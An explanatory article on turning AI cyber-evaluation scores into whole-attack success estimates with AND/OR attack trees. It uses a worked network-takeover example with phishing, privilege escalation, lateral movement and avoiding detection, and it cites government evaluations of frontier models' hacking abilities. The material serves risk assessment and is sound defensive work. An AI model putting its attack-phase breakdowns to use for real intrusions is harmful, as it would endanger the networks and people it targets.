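# Combining AI cyber sub-capability results with AND/OR attack trees

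## What attack trees are and what AI cyber evaluations report

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller sub-goals, down to steps the analyst sees no need to divide further. Security engineers have drawn such trees since at least the 1990s, mostly to find a system's weakest points. Analysts now also use them in testing AI models. Evaluators often measure a model's hacking skills one at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, but governments and AI companies would rather know whether the model could carry out a whole attack. An analyst can estimate this by making the separate skills the bottom steps of a tree and combining their scores. How far to trust the estimate depends a good deal on how the analyst combines the scores.

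### The parts of the tree

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the method widely known in *Attack Trees* (1999), using the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the diagram and is called the root. Below it are four ways to open the safe: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that the attackers can open it later. Learning the combination splits again into finding it written down or getting it from the owner. A step with nothing beneath it is called a leaf.

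Every node above the leaves is either an OR node or an AND node. An attacker reaches an OR node by succeeding at any one of its children, the nodes directly beneath it, so the four ways into the safe are the children of an OR node. An AND node requires success at all of its children. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

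Schneier first marked each leaf "possible" or "impossible" and worked up the tree. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In the safe example, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Schneier then replaced the marks with prices. An OR node takes the price of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's prices. The figure at the top is the root value, which Schneier had already described as an indication of the system's overall security in a December 1996 patent application.

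Prices also show how a tree responds to change. The cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner pays the person who knows the combination a better salary, and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the root value rises only to $60,000. This is because the attacker switches to the next cheapest option, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to make threats. Under any rule that picks the best of several alternatives, improving one defence helps only until another route becomes more attractive.

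### Fault trees and the trouble with probabilities

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace how the failure of a component can bring down a system. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023). Both kinds of tree have AND and OR gates, but the leaves of a fault tree are basic failures, while those of an attack tree are basic attack steps (*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security*, 2021). It is uncertain when attack trees were first developed from fault trees. *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software, guesses the late 1980s or early 1990s and attributes much of the early work to a US intelligence agency. Schneier's co-authors on a 1998 paper about the method included two employees of the National Security Agency.

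Probabilities are harder to estimate when the leaves are an attacker's actions instead of component failures. Engineers can count how often pumps of a given type have failed before, but an attacker looks for the weak point and adapts. When Brooke and Paige adapted fault trees to security in 2003, they recommended analyzing how the system fails over calculating probabilities, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) calls debatable in this setting.

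An evaluator can measure an AI model's success rate on a single attack step, under test conditions, by running the model on the same task ten times and counting the successes. The same test isn't possible with a criminal gang. However, the success rates of different steps can't necessarily be multiplied together, as the failure rates of unrelated pumps can.

### Skill scores and whole attacks

AI cyber evaluations produce two kinds of result, one for individual skills and one for complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produces both. Its skill tests are mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering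 skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, and the model's success rate there is an end-to-end result.

The same model can have very different success rates on individual skill tasks and on full attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level skill tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that even its expert challenges "only test specific skills in isolation".

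The 73% skill score does not directly predict the 3-in-10 completion rate. Taking the score as the chance of completing a whole attack gives an estimate more than twice too high. Treating the range as 32 expert tasks in a row, each with a 73% chance of success, gives about 1 in 24,000. The second estimate is less realistic, since most steps on a weakly defended network are presumably easier than an expert challenge, but it shows how much the result depends on the method of combination. A ranking of models by skill may not match their ranking on whole attacks either. In the comparison that dig.watch describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but completed The Last Ones only twice in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two and three completions could easily be luck.

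Some skill results are narrower still. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can build a working exploit for a vulnerability the tester supplies. NIST calls these "end-to-end exploits", but the test leaves out finding the vulnerability. This matters because a model can be better at one skill than the other, and the weaker skill limits any attack that needs both. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

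Skill scores are still needed alongside whole-attack tests, because a test range is one network under one set of conditions and usually omits parts of a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run. In May 2026 AISI described its ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy is better secured but also had no security team watching. Evidence about getting in or staying unnoticed therefore has to come from elsewhere, and someone has to combine it with the range results.

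Company policies make it hard to avoid combining sub-capability results. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework defined one of its cyber thresholds partly as "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). A pass rate on cryptography puzzles becomes evidence about such an operation only with a composition rule, which is a fixed way of combining values at OR nodes and at AND nodes.

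### The composition rule

The value of an OR node is the largest value among its children. The value of an AND node is either the product of its children's values or the smallest of them. The calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards, and the value at the top is the root value.

Schneier's "possible" and "impossible" are a special case of numeric values, with 1 for possible and 0 for impossible. An OR node that takes its largest child value is then 1 if any child is possible. An AND node is 0 if any child is impossible, whether it takes the product or the minimum of its children. The product and the minimum can differ only when leaves have values between 0 and 1, as success rates can.

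Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define exactly what the root value means when OR nodes take the maximum and AND nodes take the product. An attack is a set of leaves, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. A minimal attack reaches the root but would not do so without any one of its leaves. The root value is the probability of the most likely attack. In their example, a thief who wants a PIN code can either steal the notebook that contains it (probability 0.07) or intercept transactions (0.95) and defeat weak encryption (0.01). The second route has probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the root value is 0.07. Using the minimum instead of the product would raise the second route to 0.01 but leave the root value unchanged. They prove that if no step has more than one parent, passing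 values up node by node gives the same answer as listing every minimal attack and comparing them. Listing them all soon becomes impractical in a large tree.

Multiplying the success rates of an attack's leaves assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Attack steps often aren't independent. A company that neglects its software updates may well have neglected its monitoring too, so an attacker who gets past one obstacle there has a better than usual chance at the next. This is called positive dependence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) mention another source of it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organisation SaferAI. An attacker who has found a way to move from one machine to the next may be able to reuse it, which makes later moves likelier to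 succeed. When dependence is positive, the product of the average success rates underestimates the whole attack's chance of success, which is the main argument for considering the minimum.

### A running example

The same small tree will serve for the rest of the discussion. The goal is control of a company network. Schneier wrote out a large tree as an outline because that was easier than drawing it, and an indented list works just as well for a small one:

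- Control of the company network (AND)
  - Entry (OR)
    - Phishing: 0.6
    - Software exploit: 0.3
  - Higher privileges: 0.8
  - Movement between machines: 0.9
  - Avoiding detection: 0.5

The values are invented for illustration. Each is a success rate, so 0.6 for phishing means that tricking an employee with a false message works in six out of ten attempts. A software exploit takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Higher privileges are administrator rights, which an ordinary user lacks.

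The tree has five leaves and two nodes above them. It contains two minimal attacks, which differ only in how the attacker gets in. Entry has to come before movement between machines, and avoiding detection is more a condition that must hold throughout than a step. The order of the list does not affect the calculation, though, because a plain AND node requires all of its children, in any order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a separate gate for steps that must happen in order.

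In Schneier's safe example, the values describe how hard or expensive each step is for whoever attempts it, and Schneier advised matching the tree to knowledge about particular attackers. Here the attacker is a particular AI model, and the leaf values describe what that model can do against a particular sort of network. A stronger model has the same tree with higher values, while a better defended network lowers the values and may need a different tree.

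### Trees and chains in AI risk work

Risk researchers already use AND/OR gates for AI. Murray and colleagues apply them in nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime and espionage, and Anterola and colleagues use them in a proposal for common safety thresholds across companies. *MATRA* (2026) instead applies the method to attacks on systems built from AI agents. It gives one score for the easiest path, similar to taking the maximum at the root, and another for exposure across all feasible paths.

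Much of this work uses a chain of phases, from entry to the final damage, and full trees are rarer. A chain is a single AND node with every phase as its child. It has no alternatives, so the maximum is never used. Anterola and colleagues multiply the phases of each attack pathway in this way and add an OR gate for entry. Their model has nearly the same shape as the running example, but they combine the two entry routes with a formula other than the maximum.

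At least one group, Murray and colleagues, considered full attack trees and deliberately chose chains instead. They argue that a detailed tree has to describe a specific network, and no single network represents the variety of real ones. Data on specific set-ups are also sparse, and experts would have to supply an unmanageable number of estimates. These are good reasons, but when one way of completing a phase fails, a real attacker tries another, and a chain can only reflect that in its single number for the phase.

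## Drawing the tree: required steps and alternatives

The tree in the running example was already drawn. An analyst drawing a new tree has to decide which steps belong in it and how they fit together, and a mistake here can distort the root value as badly as a wrong success rate. The analyst first defines the goal, the attacker and the target, then lists the steps, and then tests each step by asking whether the attack could succeed without it.

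### Goal, attacker and target

For each of their nine cyber risk models, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues choose one kind of attacker, one kind of victim and one line of attack before they list any steps. In the model they document most fully, a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against companies with 75 to 250 employees. A separate model covers ransomware attacks on large companies and assumes stronger defences.

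Changing the target can remove whole branches of a tree. With the maximum at the OR node and the product at the AND node, the running example has a root value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.216. If the target were instead one of AISI's small undefended test networks, where the attacker starts inside, the tree would not need entry or avoiding detection, and the root value would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Anterola and colleagues make a similar distinction for The Last Ones, a range with a fixed way in. Their OR gate for entry applies to attacks in general but not to results from that range.

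The analyst also has to decide what the attacker can buy or borrow. The group in the ransomware model gets its ransomware from a supplier, so writing it is not a required step.

A standard catalogue is a convenient source for the first list of steps. Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts known attacker behaviour into 14 tactics, or objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the methods of achieving it. The catalogue can't serve as a tree by itself, because an attacker may skip some tactics, repeat others or take them in a different order.

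A list of skills is even less suitable, because skills don't map one to one onto attack steps. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, separates a capability from the domain in which an attacker applies it. Reconnaissance from outside a network and reconnaissance after getting in have similar purposes but involve entirely different work. A tree that includes both needs two leaves, each with its own evidence.

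### Which steps are required

For each step on the list, the analyst asks whether the attack would end if the attacker failed at it. If so, the step belongs under an AND node. If another method would achieve the same thing, the two methods belong under an OR node. If the attacker can do without the step, it is helpful but not required and should not be a child of an AND node.

In the running example, an attacker must get in, obtain administrator rights and move beyond the first machine to control the network. Whether the attacker must also avoid detection depends on the target, because detection ends an attack only if someone is watching and reacts in time.

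Murray and colleagues apply nearly the same test, excluding a tactic if they see no clear way that failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The ransomware model includes 11 of the 14 tactics and omits the other three for different reasons.

Persistence means keeping access after a restart or a change of password. Murray and colleagues cite a report that 82% of the ransomware attacks one security firm observed in 2022 included it. But they leave this step out because attackers now move so fast (another firm put the average time to a ransom at about 17 hours) that they may finish without it. How often attackers take a step is therefore weak evidence of whether they need it.

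They also omit the theft of passwords and other credentials, partly because it is useful but not essential and partly because it overlaps with gaining higher privileges. They regard evading defences as essential, but leave it out because the success rates of the other steps already reflect it.

For each step, the analyst needs to ask whether its failure would end the attack and whether another leaf already covers that failure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same team, gives both rules in general form. It avoids "nice to haves" and steps whose ways of failing repeat those of earlier steps.

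The test for a required step gives a clear answer only if the goal is clearly defined. The ransomware model describes double extortion, in which the group locks the victim's files and also threatens to publish stolen copies. Murray and colleagues treat gathering sensitive data as a required step, yet they say that failing at it results in a weaker bargaining position. Data theft is necessary for double extortion but not for getting a ransom, so an analyst who defined the goal as "the victim pays" would have to draw that part of the tree differently.

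An attacker who finds no suitable victim, or has no tools, never begins the attack. In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues therefore give reconnaissance and tool acquisition a success rate of 100%, and treat complete failure at these steps as a reduction in the number of attacks. Good preparation raises the success rates of later steps. This avoids double-counting, but someone has to remember to raise those later rates when an AI model gets better at reconnaissance.

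In an AND/OR tree, each step either succeeds or fails. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can partly succeed, for instance by stealing only some of the data they wanted.

### Alternatives, and when to split a step

Where they break a tactic into techniques, Murray and colleagues use three labels for how the techniques combine:

- AND: the attacker must succeed at every technique.
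- OR: one success is enough, and the attacker can try all the techniques in the same attack.
- CHOICE: one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one technique.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues illustrate OR with an attacker who can both deceive employees and look for flaws in a company's public-facing systems. They illustrate CHOICE with an attacker who can get stolen data out over a hidden network channel or through an insider, but who can't use one route after committing to the other because of the risk of exposure.

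A classic attack tree uses the same OR node whether the attacker can try several alternatives or only one. The analyst should note which case applies while drawing the tree, since two attempts give a better chance of success than one. In the running example, phishing and a software exploit are separate ways in, and a patient attacker might try both. If the company tightens its defences after spotting a suspicious email, Entry becomes closer to a CHOICE, where the attacker can try only one.

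Murray and colleagues split a tactic only when its techniques are essential to the scenario and there is a reason to measure AI's abilities at them separately. They don't split a tactic that attackers nearly always complete, because the extra detail would hardly change the result. They also don't split one when nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as with the ways state hackers get into a network. In the ransomware model, these rules produce a single split, which separates extorting the money from locking the files because a language model might help with the negotiation.

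### The case against detailed trees

Murray and colleagues rejected attack trees of specific networks for three reasons: representativeness, sparse data and the number of estimates. How strongly these objections apply to a tree depends on what its leaves represent.

The worry about representativeness is that AI may help attackers differently on different networks. This is a strong objection to a tree whose leaves name particular servers and programs, but a weaker one to the running example, whose leaves are general skills that can be tested on several networks.

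Sparse data are a serious problem for anyone modelling real crime, since attackers publish little and mostly reveal their successes. Someone evaluating an AI model can instead build a test environment and run the model in it as often as they can afford. But they must also show that the environment resembles the networks they are worried about, which may be just as hard.

The number of estimates is a problem for any large tree. Even the coarse ransomware model requires 50 estimates from each expert, and a tree with dozens of leaves would need far more, particularly if each success rate depended on what happened at earlier steps. Murray and colleagues add that a model with so many parameters is prone to overfitting, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the limited data. Using tests instead of experts does not remove the burden, because each additional leaf needs its own test.

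All three objections are reasons to keep the tree small, but none rules out AND and OR nodes. Murray and colleagues' own models use coarser nodes, with an AND across the tactics and the three labels for techniques below. In the methodology paper, they write "we do not reject trees", and they place fragments of trees inside a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others.

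Murray and colleagues acknowledge limitations of the coarser approach. Their models contain no alternative paths through the whole attack, and a single figure for a tactic has to cover every time the attacker uses it. An expert who estimates the chance of moving between machines must guess how many moves the attack involves and how the odds change from one to the next, which they concede may make the estimates worse. For a tree built on evaluation results, a reasonable compromise is to split a step only where each part has its own test.

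### Errors that change the root value

The most common temptation is probably to mark a helpful step as required, since a longer list looks more thorough. Suppose an analyst adds persistence to the running example as a fifth child of the top AND node, with a success rate of 0.4. The root value falls from 0.216 to about 0.086 with the product, and from 0.5 to 0.4 with the minimum. But the AI model is no less capable, and an attacker who works quickly could still take over the network without persistence.

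Adding a child to an AND node can never raise the node's value. The product falls whenever the new value is below 1, and the minimum falls whenever the new value is the lowest. Marking too many steps as required therefore makes a model look less dangerous than it is, which is the worse error when deciding on safeguards. If a step helps but isn't required, it is better to let it raise the values of the steps it helps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't represent such a step directly.

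Counting detection twice also makes the estimate too low. The running example has a leaf for avoiding detection, with a value of 0.5. If the other success rates come from tests on networks with working security monitoring, some of the failures in those tests were already due to detection. The leaf should then be left out, which raises the root value from 0.216 to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. But if the tests had no defenders, the leaf is necessary, and removing it would wrongly double the estimate.

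The same leaf can thus be right or wrong depending on where the other values come from, so the analyst can't finish the tree before looking at the evidence. Irregular treats staying hidden as a separate skill, as does *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that groups test results by skill. Murray and colleagues include it in the other steps in some of their models. Either approach can work, but an analyst who takes the tree from one source and the success rates from another may count detection twice or not at all. If only some of the tests had defenders, the leaf for staying hidden should cover only the steps whose tests had none.

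Leaving out an alternative can also lower the estimate, but under the maximum this happens only if the missing alternative is the attacker's best one. Suppose the attacker could also get in with a stolen password bought from other criminals. If this worked 40% of the time, adding it would not change the estimate, because phishing already works 60% of the time. If it worked 90% of the time, adding it would raise the root value with the product from 0.216 to 0.324.

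Trees based on skill lists are especially likely to miss such routes. Irregular's taxonomy excludes criminal purchases and the use of human helpers, on the grounds that other kinds of evaluation cover them. That is sensible for a taxonomy of hacking skills, but an attacker can combine hacking with purchases and human help.

Murray and colleagues also deliberately leave out routes. Their ransomware model allows only one way in, a flaw in a public-facing system, although a survey they cite attributes slightly more attacks on companies of about this size to compromised passwords (30%) than to such flaws (29%). They compensate by counting only the attackers who use the chosen route, which reduces their estimate from 32 groups to about 10. An analyst who wants to know what an AI model can do can't make this correction, because there is no count of attackers to adjust.

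The standard correction for unknown routes is a leak term, a small added probability that the attack succeeds in some way the model doesn't include. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every path. A tree also goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in its guidance *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies need to update their threat models regularly to include new methods of attack.

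Too fine a breakdown can distort the answer even if every leaf belongs in the tree. Suppose an analyst divides gaining higher privileges, which has a success rate of 0.8, into five smaller steps. If each succeeds about 95.6% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, their product is still 0.8. But if the analyst cautiously rounds each rate down to 0.9, the product is only 0.59. Using the minimum instead of the product makes the step look easier than it did as a whole, because the lowest of the five unrounded rates is 0.956.

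Murray and colleagues see further disadvantages when the values come from experts. Dividing a step forces the analyst to specify particular ways of doing it, which will leave out some real possibilities. Experts may also have different methods in mind for different parts, in which case the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. On the other hand, narrow steps are easier to match to narrow tests. A member of the SaferAI team also defended narrow questions in a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method on the forum LessWrong. The team member argued that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and that answers to a direct question about total risk would depend more on each expert's own picture of the world.

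### Planning and recovery from errors

An attack's success depends partly on how well the attacker chooses what to do next, notices when something hasn't worked, and goes back to try something else. These things happen between the steps, so an attack tree doesn't represent them.

The lists from which analysts draw their steps can also leave out important abilities. Irregular sorts hacking skills under five headings: gathering intelligence, developing tools and malware, using tools, staying hidden, and getting in by exploiting flaws or deceiving people. It leaves out reasoning, planning and orchestration (coordinating the parts of an attack) because they are not specific to hacking. But Irregular says that weaknesses in these areas commonly hurt AI systems' performance, and it monitors them in its own evaluations. Anthropic has noted a similar gap in MITRE ATT&CK. The catalogue does not yet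 include using AI to run the stages of an attack in sequence, decide in real time what to do next and carry on without a human. These are some of the behaviours that distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

Adding a leaf called "planning" would not solve the problem. To test whether a model can gain higher privileges, an evaluator can give it a machine on which the earlier steps are already complete. There is no comparable way to test planning alone, because a plan needs steps to arrange. Poor planning also already lowers the scores on individual skills, so a separate planning leaf would partly count the same failures twice. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now long out of date, on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. They attributed common failures to simple errors in long commands and to weak strategic reasoning, such as falling back on generic approaches or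 getting stuck trying small variations of the same idea.

Skill tests measure only the planning that a short task needs. AISI says its cyber ranges require a model to chain different capabilities over long sequences of actions. A model could have high values on every leaf and still lose track of what it had found or which machine it was on. If so, the root value would be too high.

Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gains higher privileges in half of its attempts, notices when it fails, and has time for three attempts. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of attacks, so a leaf value of 0.5 is much too low. AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text it processes, improved its progress on the ranges by up to 59%. Part of that gain presumably came from having more chances to recover.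 There's no reason to expect the errors from planning and recovery to cancel out.

Murray and colleagues list help with strategy and planning as future work, noting that multi-step benchmark tasks already require some of both. In the meantime, evaluators can address part of the problem by allowing a model as many attempts at a leaf test as a real attacker would have. The analyst should also state, next to the root value, that it is based on the assumption that the attacker can put the steps together, and that testing this assumption requires running a whole attack.

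## Giving each leaf a value from evaluation results

Each leaf's value should be the probability that the model completes that step during an attack on the kind of network the tree describes. Evaluation reports seldom give this probability. Most give the share of test tasks the model solved, and using that share as the leaf's value can greatly overstate or understate the probability.

### What a benchmark score measures

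Cybench is a widely used benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which took the fastest human teams from a few minutes to about a day. A model that scores 50% might solve every task half the time, or it might solve the easier half every time and the harder half never. Real results look more like the second case. When US and UK government testers examined OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, all five models in their comparison reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that took the fastest human teams up to 32 minutes. They solved only a few of the harder ones, and less reliably (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

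With results like these, an average of 0.5 may be wrong for every step in the tree. A step about as hard as the easy tasks should get a value near 1, and a step as hard as the difficult ones should get a value near 0. The analyst should use the success rate on the tasks that resemble the step, even though this leaves fewer results to average.

The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. In BountyBench, models must detect, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simple ways to predict how ten AI agents would do on each kind of task. The average for that kind of task predicted success rates fairly well (correlation of 0.79 with actual rates), but the agent's own average did not (−0.42). An agent's overall score can therefore hide how much better or worse it is at finding flaws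 than at exploiting them, a difference that an attack tree needs to capture.

Scoring conventions also affect the figure. If 10 of 100 runs crash and the model succeeds in 45, its success rate is 45% or 50%, depending on whether crashes count as failures. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, therefore lists a "denominator policy" for each of its 23 tasks. Several of those tasks use multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where guessing earns points and a right answer shows knowledge more than the ability to carry out an attack step.

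Finally, a score holds only for the budget and starting point of the test. The models AISI tested got further on its ranges with ten times as many tokens. ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability, so its scores don't measure the ability to find one. Neither an average number of steps completed on a test network nor a rating such as "medium" is a success rate.

### Success rates inside an attack

Even a perfect test of one skill may give the wrong value for a leaf, because an attacker reaches most steps only after succeeding at others. The figure an AND node needs is the conditional success rate, which is how often a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. For an attack with three steps,

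P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2),

where the vertical bar means "given". This equation is always true. If the analyst replaces the conditional rates with rates from separate tests, it is generally true only when the steps are independent.

To see how much positive dependence can matter, suppose half the target networks are weak and half are well defended. The model gets into 90% of the weak ones and 30% of the others, which averages 0.6. Once inside, it gains higher privileges every time on a weak network and 60% of the time on a well-defended one, which averages 0.8. These averages are the values in the running example. Three in four of the networks the model gets into are weak, so after a successful entry it gains higher privileges in 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90% of cases. A tester who places the model on machines from both kinds of network equally often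 would measure only 0.8.

The conditional rate can also be lower than the rate from a separate test. Testers usually start the model on a clean machine with clear instructions. In a real attack, the model reaches the same step with a long record of earlier commands and perhaps a mistaken idea of the network, and it may already have set off an alarm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start from prepared states. Its conclusions about real use depend on what it calls the transport assumption, that a model never does better at a step in an attack than it did in the test, whatever happened before. The tests do not check this assumption.

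An evaluator can measure conditional rates directly by running the attack from the beginning, but fewer runs reach each later step. With the values in the running example, only about 48 of 100 runs that start with phishing would get far enough to attempt moving between machines. To avoid repeating the earlier steps, the evaluator can save the state of the network and the model's own record whenever a run completes a step, and start further tests from there. These tests include the clutter that a prepared machine lacks, but they don't cover states the model rarely reaches.

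### One success in several attempts

Some evaluators count a task as solved if the model solved it at least once in several attempts, while others report the average success rate per attempt. As in the earlier example of recovery from errors, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with success rate p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.3 on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in k = 5 attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. The same model could therefore have a reported success rate of 30% or 83%, and the analyst needs to know the number of attempts before using either. In their 2025 pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked experts about a model that "can solve" a task, and found that some took this to mean the model solves it once and others that it solves it consistently.

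The right value for a leaf depends on how many attempts the attacker would get. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula is reliable only if the attempts are independent, and it gives badly wrong results when p is an average over mixed tasks. For example, a model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven has an average success rate of 0.3. Given five attempts at each task, it still solves three out of ten, although the formula predicts 83%. It's safer to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, and better still to run the five attempts and count the tasks solved.

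Attempts at a single task can also be correlated, since a model may repeat the same mistake or the target may lack the flaw the model is looking for. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example in which one hidden condition decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If the condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns, each step succeeds at rate r when tested alone. A two-step attack also succeeds at rate r, whereas independent steps would give r². Retrying within a campaign doesn't raise the success rate, because every attempt has the same outcome.

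Retries also take time and money. In the running example, five independent tries each at phishing, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines would raise the root value, computed as a product, from 0.216 to about 0.49. The root value could not exceed 0.5, the value for avoiding detection, because an attacker can't retry that step after being caught. In practice the value for avoiding detection would also fall, since each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

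The effect of retries also depends on whether a failure destroys earlier progress. Suppose an attack has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the attacker can make four tries in total. If a failure uses up only that try, the attacker completes both steps 69% of the time. If a failure at the second step sends the attacker back to the beginning, this falls to 50%. Building retries into each leaf separately makes sense only when progress survives a failure. Otherwise the analyst should apply them to the whole sequence.

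### Zeros, perfect scores and small samples

Evaluators often run a model on a task only ten times, which leaves wide uncertainty about its success rate. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval. If the model fails every run, the upper end of the interval is the success rate p at which ten failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.31, so the interval is 0 to 0.31. A model that would succeed almost a third of the time could therefore have produced the same result.

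| Observed success rate | Exact 95% interval, 10 runs | Exact 95% interval, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.69 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

Even a result in the middle of the range is uncertain. If the 0.5 for avoiding detection came from ten runs, the interval for that leaf alone would allow a root value anywhere from 0.08 to 0.35 under the product rule.

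A leaf value of 0 distorts the result most under an AND node. If the model in the running example failed to gain higher privileges in all ten runs, setting that leaf to 0 would imply that the whole attack is impossible, based on ten failures. Setting it to the upper limit of 0.31 instead would give a root value of about 0.08 with the product and 0.31 with the minimum. A zero distorts the result less under an OR node. If the software exploit never worked, the value for entry would still be 0.6, because phishing is the better route.

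Using the upper limit for every leaf makes the combined value too high. If a model fails all ten runs at each of four required steps, the product of the upper limits is 0.31⁴, or about 0.009. But a model that really succeeded 31% of the time at every step would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing all forty runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead consider all the combinations of success rates under which the complete record would still be reasonably likely. At the same confidence level, the highest product among those combinations is about 0.00006, roughly 150 times lower.

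That figure is for one uninterrupted pass through the attack. The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. In the same example, if every failed try sends the model back to the start, the forty failures are enough to conclude with 97.5% confidence that it would complete the attack at most 1% of the time within 169 tries at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failed try, the same conclusion holds for only 10 tries.

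For a single working value, an analyst can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/12 ≈ 0.08 for no successes in ten runs and 11/12 ≈ 0.92 for ten successes. The analyst should still report the interval beside this value, but the interval covers only random variation between runs. Ten runs on one task do not show how the model would do on a different task of the same kind.

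Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models solve nearly everything, can make a leaf's value too high. A leaf with the value 1 has no effect on the product or the minimum, so the step counts as guaranteed. But a perfect score shows only that nothing in the test was hard enough to stop the model, and a better defended network might stop it. It also hides any difference between two models that both achieve it.

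Benchmarks can saturate faster than people expect. According to figures in Murray and colleagues, the best Cybench scores rose from about 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% in October 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast underestimated Cybench progress in 2025 by 20 percentage points. An analyst with a saturated score needs a harder test, or should at least state that the leaf's value applies only to targets no harder than the test.

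### Asking experts to translate scores

Some steps have no suitable test. For example, neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures the ability to deceive people, so neither supports a value for the phishing leaf. Murray and colleagues convert benchmark results into probabilities by asking experts. They ask roughly how likely a given kind of attacker is to succeed at a given step, against a given kind of target, with the help of a language model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Using the hardest solved task instead of an average score avoids mixing easy and hard tasks, although models don't always solve tasks in the same order.

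The pilot study from March 2025 covered one step, in which a criminal group creates and uses malicious software. Murray and colleagues gave the experts a 25% success rate for a group without AI and showed them five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misread the questions. The experts estimated a success rate of 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

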